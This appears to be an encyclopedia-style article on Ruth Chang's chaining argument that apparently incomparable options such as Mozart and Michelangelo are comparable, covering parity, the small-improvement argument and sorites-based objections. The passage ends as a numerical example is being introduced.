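# The chaining argument that apparently incomparable options must be comparable

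## What would it mean for two options to be incomparable?

The chaining argument concerns pairs of options that seem impossible to rank. It uses a series of small changes to one option to conclude that many such pairs are comparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang sketched the argument in 1997 and gave it its full form in 2002. It belongs to value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good and what makes one thing better than another.

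The usual example is Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity. Mozart was more creative in some respects and Michelangelo in others, and neither was obviously more creative overall. But calling them exactly equal also sounds wrong. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, lists similar pairs: a career in accounting and one in skydiving, an afternoon at the museum and one hiking in the woods, a duty to keep promises and a requirement to avoid causing unnecessary pain. A hard case is a pair like these, in which each option is better in some relevant respects and there is no obvious truth about which is better overall. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any truth about how such options compare overall and, if so, what kind.

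### Better in what respect?

Chang holds that every comparison of value must be made in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete because it doesn't say in what respect Mozart is better. Similarly, one stick can be greater than another in length or in mass, but not simply greater. "Better than" therefore relates three things: X is better than Y with respect to V. "Incomparable" works the same way. Two paintings might be incomparable in beauty even though one clearly has a higher market value.

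Some supposed cases of incomparability disappear once someone specifies the respect in which the options are being compared. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on incomparability, Chang notes that cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, and that oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy. Other pairs can't be compared in a given respect because it doesn't apply to them. Fried eggs and the number nine, for example, can't be compared for beauty of sound, because neither is the sort of thing that can have it. Chang calls such pairs "noncomparable" and sets them aside, since no real choice ever depends on comparing them in that way.

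According to Chang, a covering consideration can be just a list, so this requirement does not prejudge hard cases, where no single value seems to include everything that matters. Salary, interest, liking for the people in the field and time left for family all bear on a choice of career. If no deeper value unites them, we can stipulate that "goodness as a career" names all of them together. The requirement keeps an argument consistent, because every step has to use the same list.

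As used here, two things are incommensurable when no common unit measures both of them. The word goes back to Greek mathematics, where the side and the diagonal of a square turned out to have no whole-number ratio, even though the diagonal is longer. Values can be like this too. In Chang's example, one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Incomparability, the subject of the chaining argument, is the much stronger claim that two things do not compare at all. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, suggests that people use the words interchangeably partly because they slide from the first idea to the second. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses them interchangeably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes them differently, so a reader has to check each author's usage.

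### The Trichotomy Thesis

On Chang's account, two items are comparable when at least one *positive* value relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they are related and not merely how they are not. "Better than" and "at least as good as" are positive, while "not worse than" and "neither better than nor equal to" are negative. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) draws an analogy with colour. Learning that something is red tells you its colour, while learning that it is not red only rules out one colour. The notion of a positive relation has no sharper definition than this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. That is tolerable for familiar relations but more of a problem when deciding whether an unfamiliar relation counts as positive.

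Nearly everyone has assumed that there are three positive relations. On this view, called the Trichotomy Thesis, if two items are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. The thesis is attractive because it makes value behave like length, since either one of two sticks is longer or they are the same length. Many philosophers go further and define "comparable" in terms of these three relations. The thesis is then true by definition, and anyone who proposes a fourth relation is talking about something other than comparability.

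Chang answers by imagining people who recognise only "better" and "worse", and who call two things incomparable whenever neither holds. They would call two equally good things incomparable. Intuitively, this is a mistake, because they have overlooked "equally good". But it could not be a mistake if "comparable" meant only what each group stipulated. So we must have a notion of comparability that does not come with a fixed list of relations, and it is a substantive question whether "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only three.

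This seems right, but it leaves the question open without giving any reason to think there is a fourth relation. Someone correcting people who recognize only two relations can point to a pair of equally good things, and a believer in a fourth needs an example that is as convincing. Others argue that language itself leaves no gap for a fourth relation to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl among those who hold that, for any comparative, one of two things must always be at least as tall, or as good, as the other.

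### The small-improvement argument

Why think that the three relations ever fail? The main reason is an argument that Chang named the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong took it up later. (A version about preferences is older: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.)

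Take a particular career as a corporate lawyer and a particular career as a philosopher, and fill in the details until it is as plausible as you can make it that neither is the better career. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's pay. The argument runs:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career plus $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career plus $1,000 is not better than the philosophical one.
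4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

Step 4 follows because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. If two parcels weigh the same, adding a gram to one makes it heavier than the other. The extra money improves the law job but does not make it better than the other career, so the two careers were not equally good. Given the Trichotomy Thesis, it follows that they are incomparable. Without that thesis, it follows only that none of the three familiar relations holds between them, and Chang accepts the argument in this weaker form.

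Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner suggested to Chang that the bonus might only make the job better *as a legal career*, in which case the covering consideration would shift between the premises. Comparing a job in public interest law with one in corporate law, both as legal careers, easily avoids this problem, and the same pattern returns.

Donald Regan's objection is harder to answer. He thinks that of any two items, either one is better or they are equally good, and he asks what justifies the first premise. The pattern of judgments in the argument appears when the options are very different, and people are worst at comparing such options. Perhaps we can conclude only that we don't know which career is better. Ignorance would produce the same pattern, since someone unsure whether the law job is somewhat better or somewhat worse will remain unsure after a $1,000 raise.

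Chang replies with a case that ignorance doesn't seem to explain. You taste a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, sharp and pungent, and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, soothing and fragrant. Neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better to you than the first, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, and you have all the relevant information. An objector would have to hold that there is a fact about which drink tastes better to you that you could not know even in principle. Jeff McMahan raised a practical worry, drawn from experience with whiskeys, that the memory of the first drink fades before the second arrives. Chang suggests replacing the drinks with two dresses, both in view at once.

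One good case is enough to show that the three relations sometimes fail. But careers are not matters of taste, so Chang uses a different example for them. An appointments committee must decide whether Aye or Bea has shown more philosophical talent in print. Its members read everything, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more. According to Chang, their care gives them positive evidence that neither is better, so they are not reporting uncertainty, and anyone who thinks they are wrong must explain why careful people keep making the same error. This example is less convincing than the coffee one, because a committee can have excellent evidence that neither candidate is *much* better without being able to rule out a slight edge.

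Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on judgments about particular pairs. Take any two very different careers, X and Y, where a large enough raise would make X better than Y and a large enough pay cut would make it worse. Suppose that adding a single dollar can never change X from worse than Y to better than Y. Then at some salary X is neither better nor worse than Y. The two can't be equally good at that salary, because fifty cents more would then make X better and fifty cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the supposition. So at that salary X is not better than Y, worse than Y, or equally good.

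### Vagueness, and four diagnoses

We should be suspicious of the premise that one dollar never makes the difference, as Chang says. It resembles the premise of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek *soros*, "heap". One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't; if two don't, three don't; and so on. Each step seems harmless, but together they lead to the false conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap.

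The trouble arises because "heap" is vague. Some piles are clearly heaps, some clearly aren't, and others are borderline cases that counting every grain wouldn't settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most theorists think the reasoning is flawed. Many of them think that at least one step of the form "if this many grains don't make a heap, one more won't" is false, or at least less than true, though we cannot say which. "Better than" might be vague in the same way. As the lawyer's salary rises a dollar at a time, the job goes from clearly worse than the philosopher's to clearly better, perhaps passing through a range where "better" has no definite application.

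There are four diagnoses of a hard case like Mozart and Michelangelo. Epistemicists about hard cases, such as Regan, think that one of them is more creative or they are equally creative, but we do not know which. Incomparabilists such as Raz think that no positive relation holds between them. On the vagueness view, whose best-known defender is John Broome, it is indeterminate which of "better", "worse" and "equally good" applies. Chang thinks that the two are comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". The first three diagnoses assume the Trichotomy Thesis.

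The example of the coffee and the tea does not help much in choosing between the last three. Knowing exactly how both drinks taste does not guarantee that "tastes better" has a definite application to them. The example does not quite rule out ignorance either. On the epistemic theory of vagueness, even "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, and someone who accepts this may not be surprised by the claim that "tastes better" has one too.

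Chang's two definitions of incomparability also differ over vagueness. Under the 1997 definition, two items are incomparable with respect to a covering value if, for every positive relation, it is *not true* that the relation holds between them, where "not true" includes "neither true nor false". Chang wanted a definition neutral about the source of the failure, because Broome was arguing in the same volume that incomparability might result from vagueness. By this standard, if it is indeterminate whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative, and no other positive relation holds, then the two are incomparable. Under the 2002 definition, items are incomparable only if nothing but negative relations holds between them, and indeterminacy becomes a rival diagnosis. Chang credits defenders of that diagnosis with rightly suspecting that comparability has not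 failed.

If a small change moves a pair from a clear case of "better" to a borderline one, it may have made a comparable pair incomparable under the 1997 definition, but not under the 2002 definition. The claim that small changes never destroy comparability is therefore stronger under the 1997 definition.

### Does a justified choice need comparable options?

Chang thinks incomparability matters because a justified choice between two options requires that they be comparable. Suppose you are judging a piano competition between Anastice and Beatrice, and what matters is musical talent. You can't defend giving Anastice the prize by praising her phrasing if Beatrice is more talented overall. If the two are incomparable in talent, nothing you could say about their talent would justify either decision. You could still award the prize on some other basis, such as pleasing the event's underwriter,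 who is Anastice's uncle, but then you have switched to a different choice. In a later defence of the view, Chang adds that people choosing between careers seem to themselves to be acting on reasons, whereas if the careers were incomparable, people would only be "plumping", or going for one for no reason.

Raz denies the requirement. He thinks that when the reasons for a banana and for a pear are incomparable, each fruit is "rationally eligible", meaning there is sufficient reason to choose either, and you take the one you want. Amartya Sen's account of maximization has a similar implication, since it requires only that you choose something that isn't worse than any alternative.

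Chang objects that such views allow a series of permissible trades to leave you worse off. Suppose you swap a cup of hot tea for a coffee that is incomparable with it, then swap the coffee for a cup of lukewarm tea that is incomparable with the coffee. Each trade was permissible, but you now have a worse cup of tea than you started with. This is a real problem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also arises for anyone who permits a free choice between options that are on a par. Broome is not much troubled by it, because he thinks people may change their minds and end up worse off, and the puzzle arises only if they endorse both decisions at the same time.

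Chang also objects that Raz treats practical reason too much like the law. Brushing your teeth is legal by default because no law addresses it. But practical reason covers everything we do intentionally, so a lack of reasons against a choice is not enough to justify it. Raz could answer that the banana is eligible because there are good reasons to eat it. If that answer is right, a person can choose well between careers in law and philosophy even if the two are incomparable, and the chaining argument matters less for practical life than Chang supposes.

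## How does the chaining argument work?

Chang first made the chaining argument in 1997, in reply to the common explanation that hard cases arise because the values involved are too different to compare. On this view, perhaps nothing could settle whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, because Mozart's creativity lay in music and Michelangelo's in the visual arts.

The reply uses Talentlessi, an invented and very bad artist in Michelangelo's field. Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi. But Talentlessi has the same kinds of creative merit as Michelangelo, only to a much smaller degree. So if the difference between music and the visual arts made Mozart incomparable with Michelangelo, it would also make him incomparable with Talentlessi, which he is not. Chang calls the comparison of Mozart with Talentlessi "nominal-notable" because it sets an exceptionally poor ("nominal")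 example of a value against an exceptionally fine ("notable") one, and the notable example is better by definition.

An incomparabilist could instead say that great artists are incomparable because of the particular way each was creative. Chang next considers Talentlessi+, who has the same kinds of merit as Talentlessi but is slightly more creative. It would be odd if Mozart were comparable with Talentlessi but not with Talentlessi+. A chain of such slight improvements eventually reaches Michelangelo, and no single step looks big enough to make comparison impossible. Chang concludes that if Mozart is comparable with anyone on the chain, he is comparable with everyone on it.

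Chang's doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), gives a bolder version in which the improvement can be any size, as long as it makes the thing better in one respect and worse in none. Suppose your favourite old shoes are neither better nor worse for you than $200, and $201 would not be better than the shoes either. But $1,000 clearly would be. Since $1,000 differs from $200 only in giving you more financial security, the shoes must be comparable with $200 too. Chang supports the bolder version by adding up small improvements, so both versions depend on the small steps.

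### The argument in full

The 2002 version changes one respect of creativity at a time. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets it out as a series of numbered premises, and a shortened form looks like this:

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi in creativity, because Mozart is more creative.
2. A series of possible sculptors runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only by a small change in a single respect of creativity.
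3. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
4. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

We reach the conclusion by applying premise 3 at every step between Talentlessi and Michelangelo. If there are a thousand steps, we apply it a thousand times. Nearly all of these sculptors are imaginary, but the argument only requires them to be possible. Different steps can change different respects. Rabinowicz (2008) points out in *Value Relations* that if the poor item is worse in several respects, each of them has to improve somewhere in the series.

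The 2002 version does not require each sculptor to be more creative overall than the one before, because improving something in one respect can make it worse overall. In Chang's example, a life with more pleasure may be worse because too much pleasure unbalances it. This doesn't affect the argument, because premise 3 concerns how each sculptor compares with Mozart, not how the sculptors compare with one another.

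Premise 3 applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle (the "small-difference principle" from here on). It holds that when two items are very different but comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.

This principle is weaker than the claim that comparability is transitive, meaning that if A is comparable with B, and B with C, then A is comparable with C. Chang needs comparability to carry over only when B and C are almost exactly alike. Transitivity would make the chain unnecessary, because Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi and so would be comparable with each other. But incomparabilists have good reason to deny transitivity, since they think that Talentlessi is worse than both artists and that the two artists are still incomparable with each other.

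Chang's main reason for thinking that a small change can't make two comparable options incomparable is that the alternative is hard to believe. If a career in hang gliding and a career in corporate law are comparable, it seems implausible that they would stop being comparable because the lawyer moves to a slightly smaller office.

Chang also argues from the idea of an evaluative difference. Any two comparable things have a difference in value, which is zero if they are equally good. Incomparable things have no such difference, not even zero. Similarly, a bank account can have a balance of zero, while a person without an account has no balance at all. Withdrawing a penny changes the balance but doesn't close the account, and Chang finds it just as incredible that a tiny change to one career could turn a pair that has a difference in value into a pair that has none.

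### Where the principle fails

A comment from an anonymous referee led Chang to a case where a tiny change has this effect. From the 1930s on, many economists held that one person's well-being cannot be compared with another's. They could still rank some situations by a Pareto rule, under which one situation is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If everyone is equally well off in both, neither is better. In all other cases, the situations are incomparable.

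Write your well-being first and mine second. By this rule (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, because you do better in one and I do better in the other. Now raise your well-being in (9, 10) by 1. The result is (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), because I gain and you lose nothing. Run the change backwards and a small loss turns a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Making the loss smaller doesn't help, since (9.999, 10) is also incomparable with (10, 9). (The example shows, too, that comparability is not transitive under such a rule. Both (10, 9) and (9, 10) are comparable with (10, 10), but not with each other.)

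Chang therefore restricts the small-difference principle to cases where we compare things by balancing one respect against another, as when we weigh a high salary against a pleasant place to work. The Pareto rule forbids balancing your well-being against mine, so the principle does not apply there. Chang admits that balancing is especially difficult in hard cases, but sees no general rule that would make the options in such cases incomparable. We have to settle case by case whether the argument applies.

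This concession weakens the argument from evaluative differences. Under the Pareto rule, (10, 10) and (10, 9) differ in value, but there is no difference in value between (9.999, 10) and (10, 9), not even a difference of zero. So a tiny change *can* take us from some difference to none. Chang needs a reason to think that balancing, unlike applying a rule, could never stop yielding a comparison after such a small change, and the main support for this is the intuition about careers.

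Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also objects that the principle is too strong because it severely limits the space for incomparability. In the thesis, Chang considers whether the argument proves too much, and replies that it doesn't by itself show that everything is comparable, since someone would still have to find a chain ending in a clear comparison for every hard case. Chang expected that this could be done, and believed that there is no incomparability.

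### Does the first comparison involve any balancing?

If the principle holds only where we can balance one respect against another, the argument needs to start with a case of balancing. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, thinks that it doesn't. Talentlessi seems worse than Mozart in every respect of creativity, so we can rank Mozart above him without balancing anything, just as we can rank (10, 10) above (9, 9) by the Pareto rule.

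Boot makes the point with two careers that Chang had described. Each is scored on salary and working environment. Career A has the better salary and career B the better environment, and they form a hard case. Career C is the same as A except that its salary is terrible.

| Career | Salary | Environment | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 10 | |
| C | 1 | 5 | worse in both respects |
| C with a raise to 5 | 5 | 5 | same salary, worse environment |
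| C with a raise to 6 | 6 | 5 | better salary, worse environment |
| A | 10 | 5 | much better salary, worse environment |

The chain goes from C to A in small salary raises. Comparing an option in the chain with B requires weighing salary against environment only once the salary exceeds 5, because until then B is at least as good in both. An incomparabilist can say that comparability with B ends at that point, and the clear comparison between B and C is no evidence against this.

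The obvious repair is to start the chain at (6, 5), which is slightly better than B on salary and much worse on environment, and to claim that B is still the better career. Boot objects that this claim assumes what is in dispute. The scores have no common unit, so we can't just say that a deficit of five outweighs a lead of one. If we instead shrink the salary lead to a few cents, B is clearly better, but only because we can ignore a few cents altogether, and then we are comparing the careers on environment alone. Boot uses the term "insignificant amount fallacy" for inferring from such a case that large differences can be balanced.

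Boot's objection seriously weakens the Mozart example. It isn't clear that Mozart and Michelangelo were better in different respects of creativity. Boot suggests that music and painting may just be two ways of showing the same qualities, such as originality and technical skill, and the example doesn't specify who had more of which.

But a chain can start from better cases. Chang's 1997 essay describes a railway with rickety tracks and rusty switches. Taking the train is more relaxing than driving in one way, because you avoid traffic, but the trains are so unreliable that driving is clearly more relaxing overall. Avoiding traffic is not a trivial advantage, so this looks like a real case of balancing. Similarly, a job that pays five per cent more but will probably ruin your back is worse for almost anyone. Boot replies that taking the higher-paying job may not be irrational, but this is hard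 to believe as a claim about every such case.

Boot's strongest reply is that perhaps we can balance two respects when one difference is much larger than the other, but not when they are more evenly matched. Raz held a similar view. Regan gives the example of two kinds of life: great success in one may be better than middling success in the other, although middling successes in the two cannot be compared. Boot adds that something relevant changes along the chain, since at the start we are rationally required to choose one option, and by the end we may choose either. This change alone can't show that the options have become incomparable, because Chang agrees that we may choose either of two options that are on a par. But it does undermine the impression that nothing important happens between the two ends.

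It matters what Chang means by confining the principle to respects that can be balanced. If we only need to be able to balance them in *some* pairs along the chain, the railway example meets that condition, but Raz can say that balancing becomes impossible later in the chain. If we must be able to balance them in *every* pair, we can't know that the principle covers Mozart and Michelangelo until we know that they can be balanced, which is very close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

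### Is there always a suitable chain?

Chang must also defend Premise 2, but she needs only one hard case with a suitable chain. Anyone who denies that there is such a case must hold that whenever "better", "worse" and "equally good" all fail to apply, no series of small changes to one option could lead to a clear comparison. The Talentlessi example makes that implausible, since we can make almost anything bad enough to be clearly worse than something excellent of a different kind.

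A subtler worry is that a long series of small changes might bring in something new. Suppose we compare a career in hang gliding with a legal career that pays $82,000, which Chang gives as the median income in the United States at the time. We raise the legal salary a little at a time until it reaches $515,600, the average income of the richest one per cent of households. By then the lawyer has also joined what Chang calls the "upper-class swells", and membership of that class may itself count towards the goodness of the career. If so, one of the steps did more than change the salary slightly, and the small-difference principle does not cover it. The legal career at the top salary may be clearly better than hang gliding, but we can't infer from this that the legal career at $82,000 is comparable with hang gliding.

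Chang suggests giving the lower-paid versions of the career a little of the new value too, so that it is there all along. The more interesting repair uses two chains. Instead of improving the legal career until it is clearly better than the original hang-gliding career, improve it only moderately, and make the hang-gliding career worse by small steps until the comparison is clear. Then work back:

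1. The improved legal career is comparable with the worsened hang-gliding career.
2. Undo the improvements to the legal career one at a time. By the small-difference principle, the original legal career is comparable with the worsened hang-gliding career.
3. Undo the damage to the hang-gliding career one step at a time. By the same principle, the two original careers are comparable.

If we alter both careers, each can change less than it would if we altered only one, so we are less likely to introduce a new value. Some risk remains, because worsening a career far enough might also remove a value, such as the independence that made it attractive. Boot would also question Chang's claim that the Talentlessi chain avoids this problem, arguing that bad painting is a deficient, incomplete form of a value that great painting has in full. Still, it would be surprising if every possible chain failed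 in this way, so the small-difference principle is the weaker premise.

### From comparability to parity

If the chaining argument succeeds, it shows that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but not how they compare. Parity follows only if the small-improvement argument rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good".

Someone who believes the Trichotomy Thesis can therefore accept every link of the chain. Regan, for example, could agree that the two artists are comparable, conclude that either one is more creative or they are equally creative, and attribute our difficulty to ignorance. Regan would then reject the small-improvement argument. In *How It All Relates*, Andersson (2017) also rejects both incomparability and parity in hard cases, and argues that one of the three familiar relations always holds, though sometimes we don't know which and sometimes it is indeterminate which. Raz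 instead keeps the small-improvement argument and rejects the chain. Only someone who accepts both arguments has to give up the Trichotomy Thesis.

For someone in Raz's position, most of the steps in the chain hardly matter. Mozart is more creative than the early sculptors, but at some point he is no longer more creative than the next sculptor, nor less creative, nor equally creative. Discussing a similar chain in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson (2007) observes that this first step outside the three familiar relations is the controversial one. A committed believer in trichotomy will refuse to take it, but anyone who does has already accepted a pair that is comparable in some fourth way and has much less reason to object to the later steps.

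### What would parity be?

An argument by elimination establishes only what the fourth relation is not. Chang sketched a positive account in 1997, in which a difference in value can be zero or nonzero and can favour one side or neither. If one thing is better than another, the difference is nonzero and favours the better thing. If two things are equally good, the difference is zero and favours neither. Parity would be the remaining possibility, a nonzero difference that favours neither.

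Chang compares some differences in value to distances, which have a size but no direction. London is 345 air miles from Glasgow, and Glasgow is 345 air miles from London. Similarly, the absolute difference between 3 and 5 is 2, whichever number we start from. Chang admits that these examples also involve a difference with a direction, since 5 is greater than 3, but proposes that differences in value can have no direction at all.

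The thesis adds a rough numerical model, which represents the difference between two things as a range rather than a single number. If the whole range is above zero, the first thing is better. If the range extends to both sides of zero, the two are on a par. For instance, if the difference between a legal and a philosophical career runs from −3 to +4, an improvement worth 1 to the legal career shifts the range to between −2 and +5. The range still includes zero, so the improved career is still not better, as in the small-improvement argument. Chang calls the model idealised because it assumes exact units of value that we usually don't have.

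Carlson finds the comparison with distance seriously flawed. Things can be longer, heavier or better than one another, but no city is "distancier" than another, because distance is a relation between two cities and not a property that one has more of. If we instead compare a property that cities have to different degrees, such as how far north they are, the difference favours one of them. Chang could say that things on a par differ in the quality of their value and not in how much they have, but to Carlson that sounds more like incomparability.

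Carlson defines parity using only "better than". Roughly, two things are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third thing is better than one of them but only just falls short of being better than the other. They are also on a par if the same holds with "worse" in place of "better". This definition makes parity much less mysterious, but it doesn't independently support the chaining argument, because Carlson relies on that argument to show that things related in this way are comparable.

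Rabinowicz, developing an idea of Joshua Gert's, explains parity through preferences instead. One thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, while two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either one. This account shows how parity is possible without appealing to differences that favour neither side, though Rabinowicz does not set out to defend Chang's arguments that parity actually occurs.

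## Is the argument a sorites paradox, or does it beg the question?

The chaining argument has the same form as the sorites paradox. Elson sets it beside this argument about money:

1. Someone with £1 is not rich.
2. If someone with a given number of pounds is not rich, then someone with one pound more is not rich.
3. So someone with £1,000,000 is not rich.

Applying the second premise 999,999 times takes us from a truth to an obvious falsehood. The chaining argument replaces "not rich" with "comparable with Mozart", the extra pound with a small improvement to a sculptor, and the premise about one more pound with the small-difference principle. If "comparable" has an unclear boundary, as "rich" does, the principle might seem true at every step and still lead to a false conclusion.

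Philosophers have used such chains on other subjects. In *Identity Through Possible Worlds* (1967), Roderick Chisholm imagined Adam and Noah exchanging their properties a little at a time, beginning with their ages, until each was exactly as the other had been. If no small exchange can turn Adam into someone else, the man who ends up with all of Noah's original properties is still Adam. Chang does not cite this puzzle in the 1997 introduction or the 2002 article, so it is a precedent for the form of the argument rather than a known source.

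### Is "comparable" a vague word?

Chang replies that an argument can have this form and be sound. Zero is a natural number, and if any number is a natural number, so is the next one. It follows by mathematical induction that 1, 2, 3 and all the rest are natural numbers. The argument about money fails because "rich" is vague, so an objector needs to show more than that the chaining argument has a long series of small steps.

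Elson agrees, but thinks the resemblance means Chang must show that the chaining argument is not a sorites. This seems fair. By definition, adding one to a natural number always gives another natural number, but the meaning of "comparable" does not similarly guarantee that a small change to a sculptor preserves comparability.

Chang offers a reason to think that "comparable" is not vague. Vague adjectives such as "red", "round" and "bald" apply in degrees, since one man can be balder than another, but comparability does not seem to come in degrees. Whether one thing is much better than another or only slightly better, the two are simply comparable. Chang likens comparability to a toggle, but admits that this argument may not be decisive.

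The word "comparable" could be vague even if comparability doesn't come in degrees. Death doesn't come in degrees, but the moment at which someone dies can be unclear. Some philosophers also recognise something close to degrees of comparability. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, describes unpublished work by Hájek and Rabinowicz on "degrees of incommensurability", in which one of two things on a par can be *almost* better than the other.

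Chang relies more on an indirect argument. She argues separately that hard cases are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Suppose she is right, and all three definitely fail to hold between Mozart and Michelangelo. According to Chang, whether the two are comparable could then be unclear only if comparability included some fourth relation. But anyone who accepts that has already conceded that parity is possible. She concludes that if hard cases are not borderline cases of the three familiar relations, they are not borderline cases of "comparable" either.

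### A blurred edge

This last argument may be right about Mozart and Michelangelo, but Elson points out that the vagueness could lie elsewhere in the chain. A billionaire is not a borderline case of "rich", but "rich" is still vague, because it is unclear whether some people with much less money are rich. Similarly, an incomparabilist can hold that Mozart is definitely comparable with Talentlessi and definitely incomparable with Michelangelo, but that it is vague where between Talentlessi and Michelangelo the comparability ends. Elson calls this view Fuzzy Hard Incomparabilism.

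When a sculptor is a borderline case, it is unclear whether he is less creative than Mozart, and therefore whether the two are comparable. We don't need a fourth relation to explain this, because Chang's argument applies only to pairs for which "better", "worse" and "equally good" all *definitely* fail, and here "worse" does not definitely fail.

Chang comes close to considering this view. In the 2002 article, Chang imagines an incomparabilist who says that there is no definite point at which worsened versions of Michelangelo become comparable with Mozart, although Talentlessi is definitely comparable with him. But Chang then treats this as the claim that it is indeterminate whether Mozart or Michelangelo is better, and argues against that claim. The incomparabilist need not accept that claim, and can say that neither artist is better and that only the point where incomparability ends is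 unclear.

A blurred edge would also explain why the small-difference principle is so appealing. Following Crispin Wright, philosophers call a word "tolerant" when some changes seem too small to affect whether it applies. One hair, for example, never seems to make the difference between being bald and not being bald. Elson notes that Chang defends the principle much as people usually defend claims like this, by saying it is hard to believe that so small a change could have such an effect. If the zone of incomparability had a blurred edge, the principle would be false but we would find it just as compelling, so its appeal is no evidence against a blurred edge.

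This is a powerful objection, because intuition is the principle's main support. But Elson admits that it does not show that parity is impossible, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument is a sorites only if the word in question is true of the first thing in the series and false of the last. We know a millionaire is rich, so we know the argument about money goes wrong somewhere. We can't say that Mozart and Michelangelo are obviously incomparable, because that is the point in dispute.

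Running the two arguments backwards makes this clearer. If losing a pound never stops a rich person from being rich, then someone with £1 is rich, so the argument about money leads to a falsehood in both directions. If we assume that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable and work back down the chain using the small-difference principle, we reach the absurd conclusion that Mozart is incomparable with Talentlessi. So either the principle is false or Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Incomparabilists will reject the principle and Chang will reject the assumption, and we cannot tell from the chain alone who is right.

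### Can we check the steps one at a time?

We can make progress by asking whether we have any reason to accept the later steps apart from the principle. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson compares the chaining argument with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. Someone wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each increase is too small to feel and earns the wearer $10,000. Every increase seems worth accepting, but at setting 1,000 the wearer would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

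Asgeirsson thinks the series of offers is not a true sorites, because we can judge separately that each offer brings more money and no noticeable extra pain. Elson disagrees, and thinks it becomes vague along the way whether the next increase in pain is worth the money. In Chang's argument, we can judge each step separately only near the start of the chain. We can see that Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, or than someone slightly better than Talentlessi, without using any principle. Close to Michelangelo, we can no longer see how the sculptor at that step compares with Mozart. Our only reason to call them comparable is that we reached that conclusion by applying the principle repeatedly.

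Asgeirsson also applies a logic developed by Elia Zardini, in which valid steps do not always add up to a valid argument. A claim we have independent grounds for gives us reason to accept what follows from it, but a claim we accept *only* because it follows from something else may not. Someone using this logic could accept the small-difference principle without having to conclude that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Asgeirsson calls this arguably the most radical way to block a sorites, and adds that blocking Chang's argument this way would not prove that it is a sorites. The point about independent grounds does not depend on Zardini's logic, and it damages Chang's argument more than the appeal to that logic does.

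### A sharp edge

An incomparabilist could say instead that incomparability has a sharp boundary. After some exact number of improvements, say 670, the sculptor would still be less creative than Mozart, but one more improvement would make the two incomparable. On this view "comparable" is not vague, so the chaining argument is not a sorites.

But the small-difference principle is then just a denial of the opponent's belief in a sharp edge. If Chang could establish the principle in some other way, she would refute the sharp edge without needing Talentlessi or the chain. Elson therefore presents a dilemma. If the edge is blurred, we should treat the argument as a sorites until someone shows otherwise. If it is sharp, the argument adds nothing to whatever case there is for the principle.

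Andersson similarly suggests that Chang may be begging the question by assuming the principle. The principle also leaves very little room for incomparability, because if it is true, two things could be incomparable only if no series of small changes to either would lead to a clear comparison. Such pairs would be rare outside the cases Chang exempts, such as those covered by the Pareto rule.

A premise begs the question if no one could have reason to accept it before accepting the conclusion. Conflict with the opponent's view is not enough, since the premises of every valid argument conflict with the denial of its conclusion. The small-difference principle does not beg the question in this sense, because a person might find it compelling and also think that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, without noticing that the two beliefs conflict. The chaining argument is a good way to show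 the conflict, but a much less good way to decide which belief to give up, especially given Elson's explanation of why the principle would seem true even if it were false. Asgeirsson similarly asks whether the principle is really more intuitive than the Trichotomy Thesis, which Chang uses it to overturn.

### An example with numbers

A simple model, not meant as a real way to measure creativity, shows how a small change could make two comparable options incomparable. Suppose we compare creativity in two respects. Mozart scores 8 in the first and 4 in the second, or (8, 4), and Michelangelo scores (4, 8). Any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable for the first respect, and the second gets the rest. One artist is more creative than another only if he has the higher total on *every* reasonable weighting.

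A poor sculptor scores (4, 0). If we raise his second score by 0.1 at a time, he reaches Michelangelo's (4, 8) after 80 steps. The table gives the sculptor's totals at the two extreme weights. If Mozart is ahead of him at both extremes, Mozart is ahead at every weight between them.

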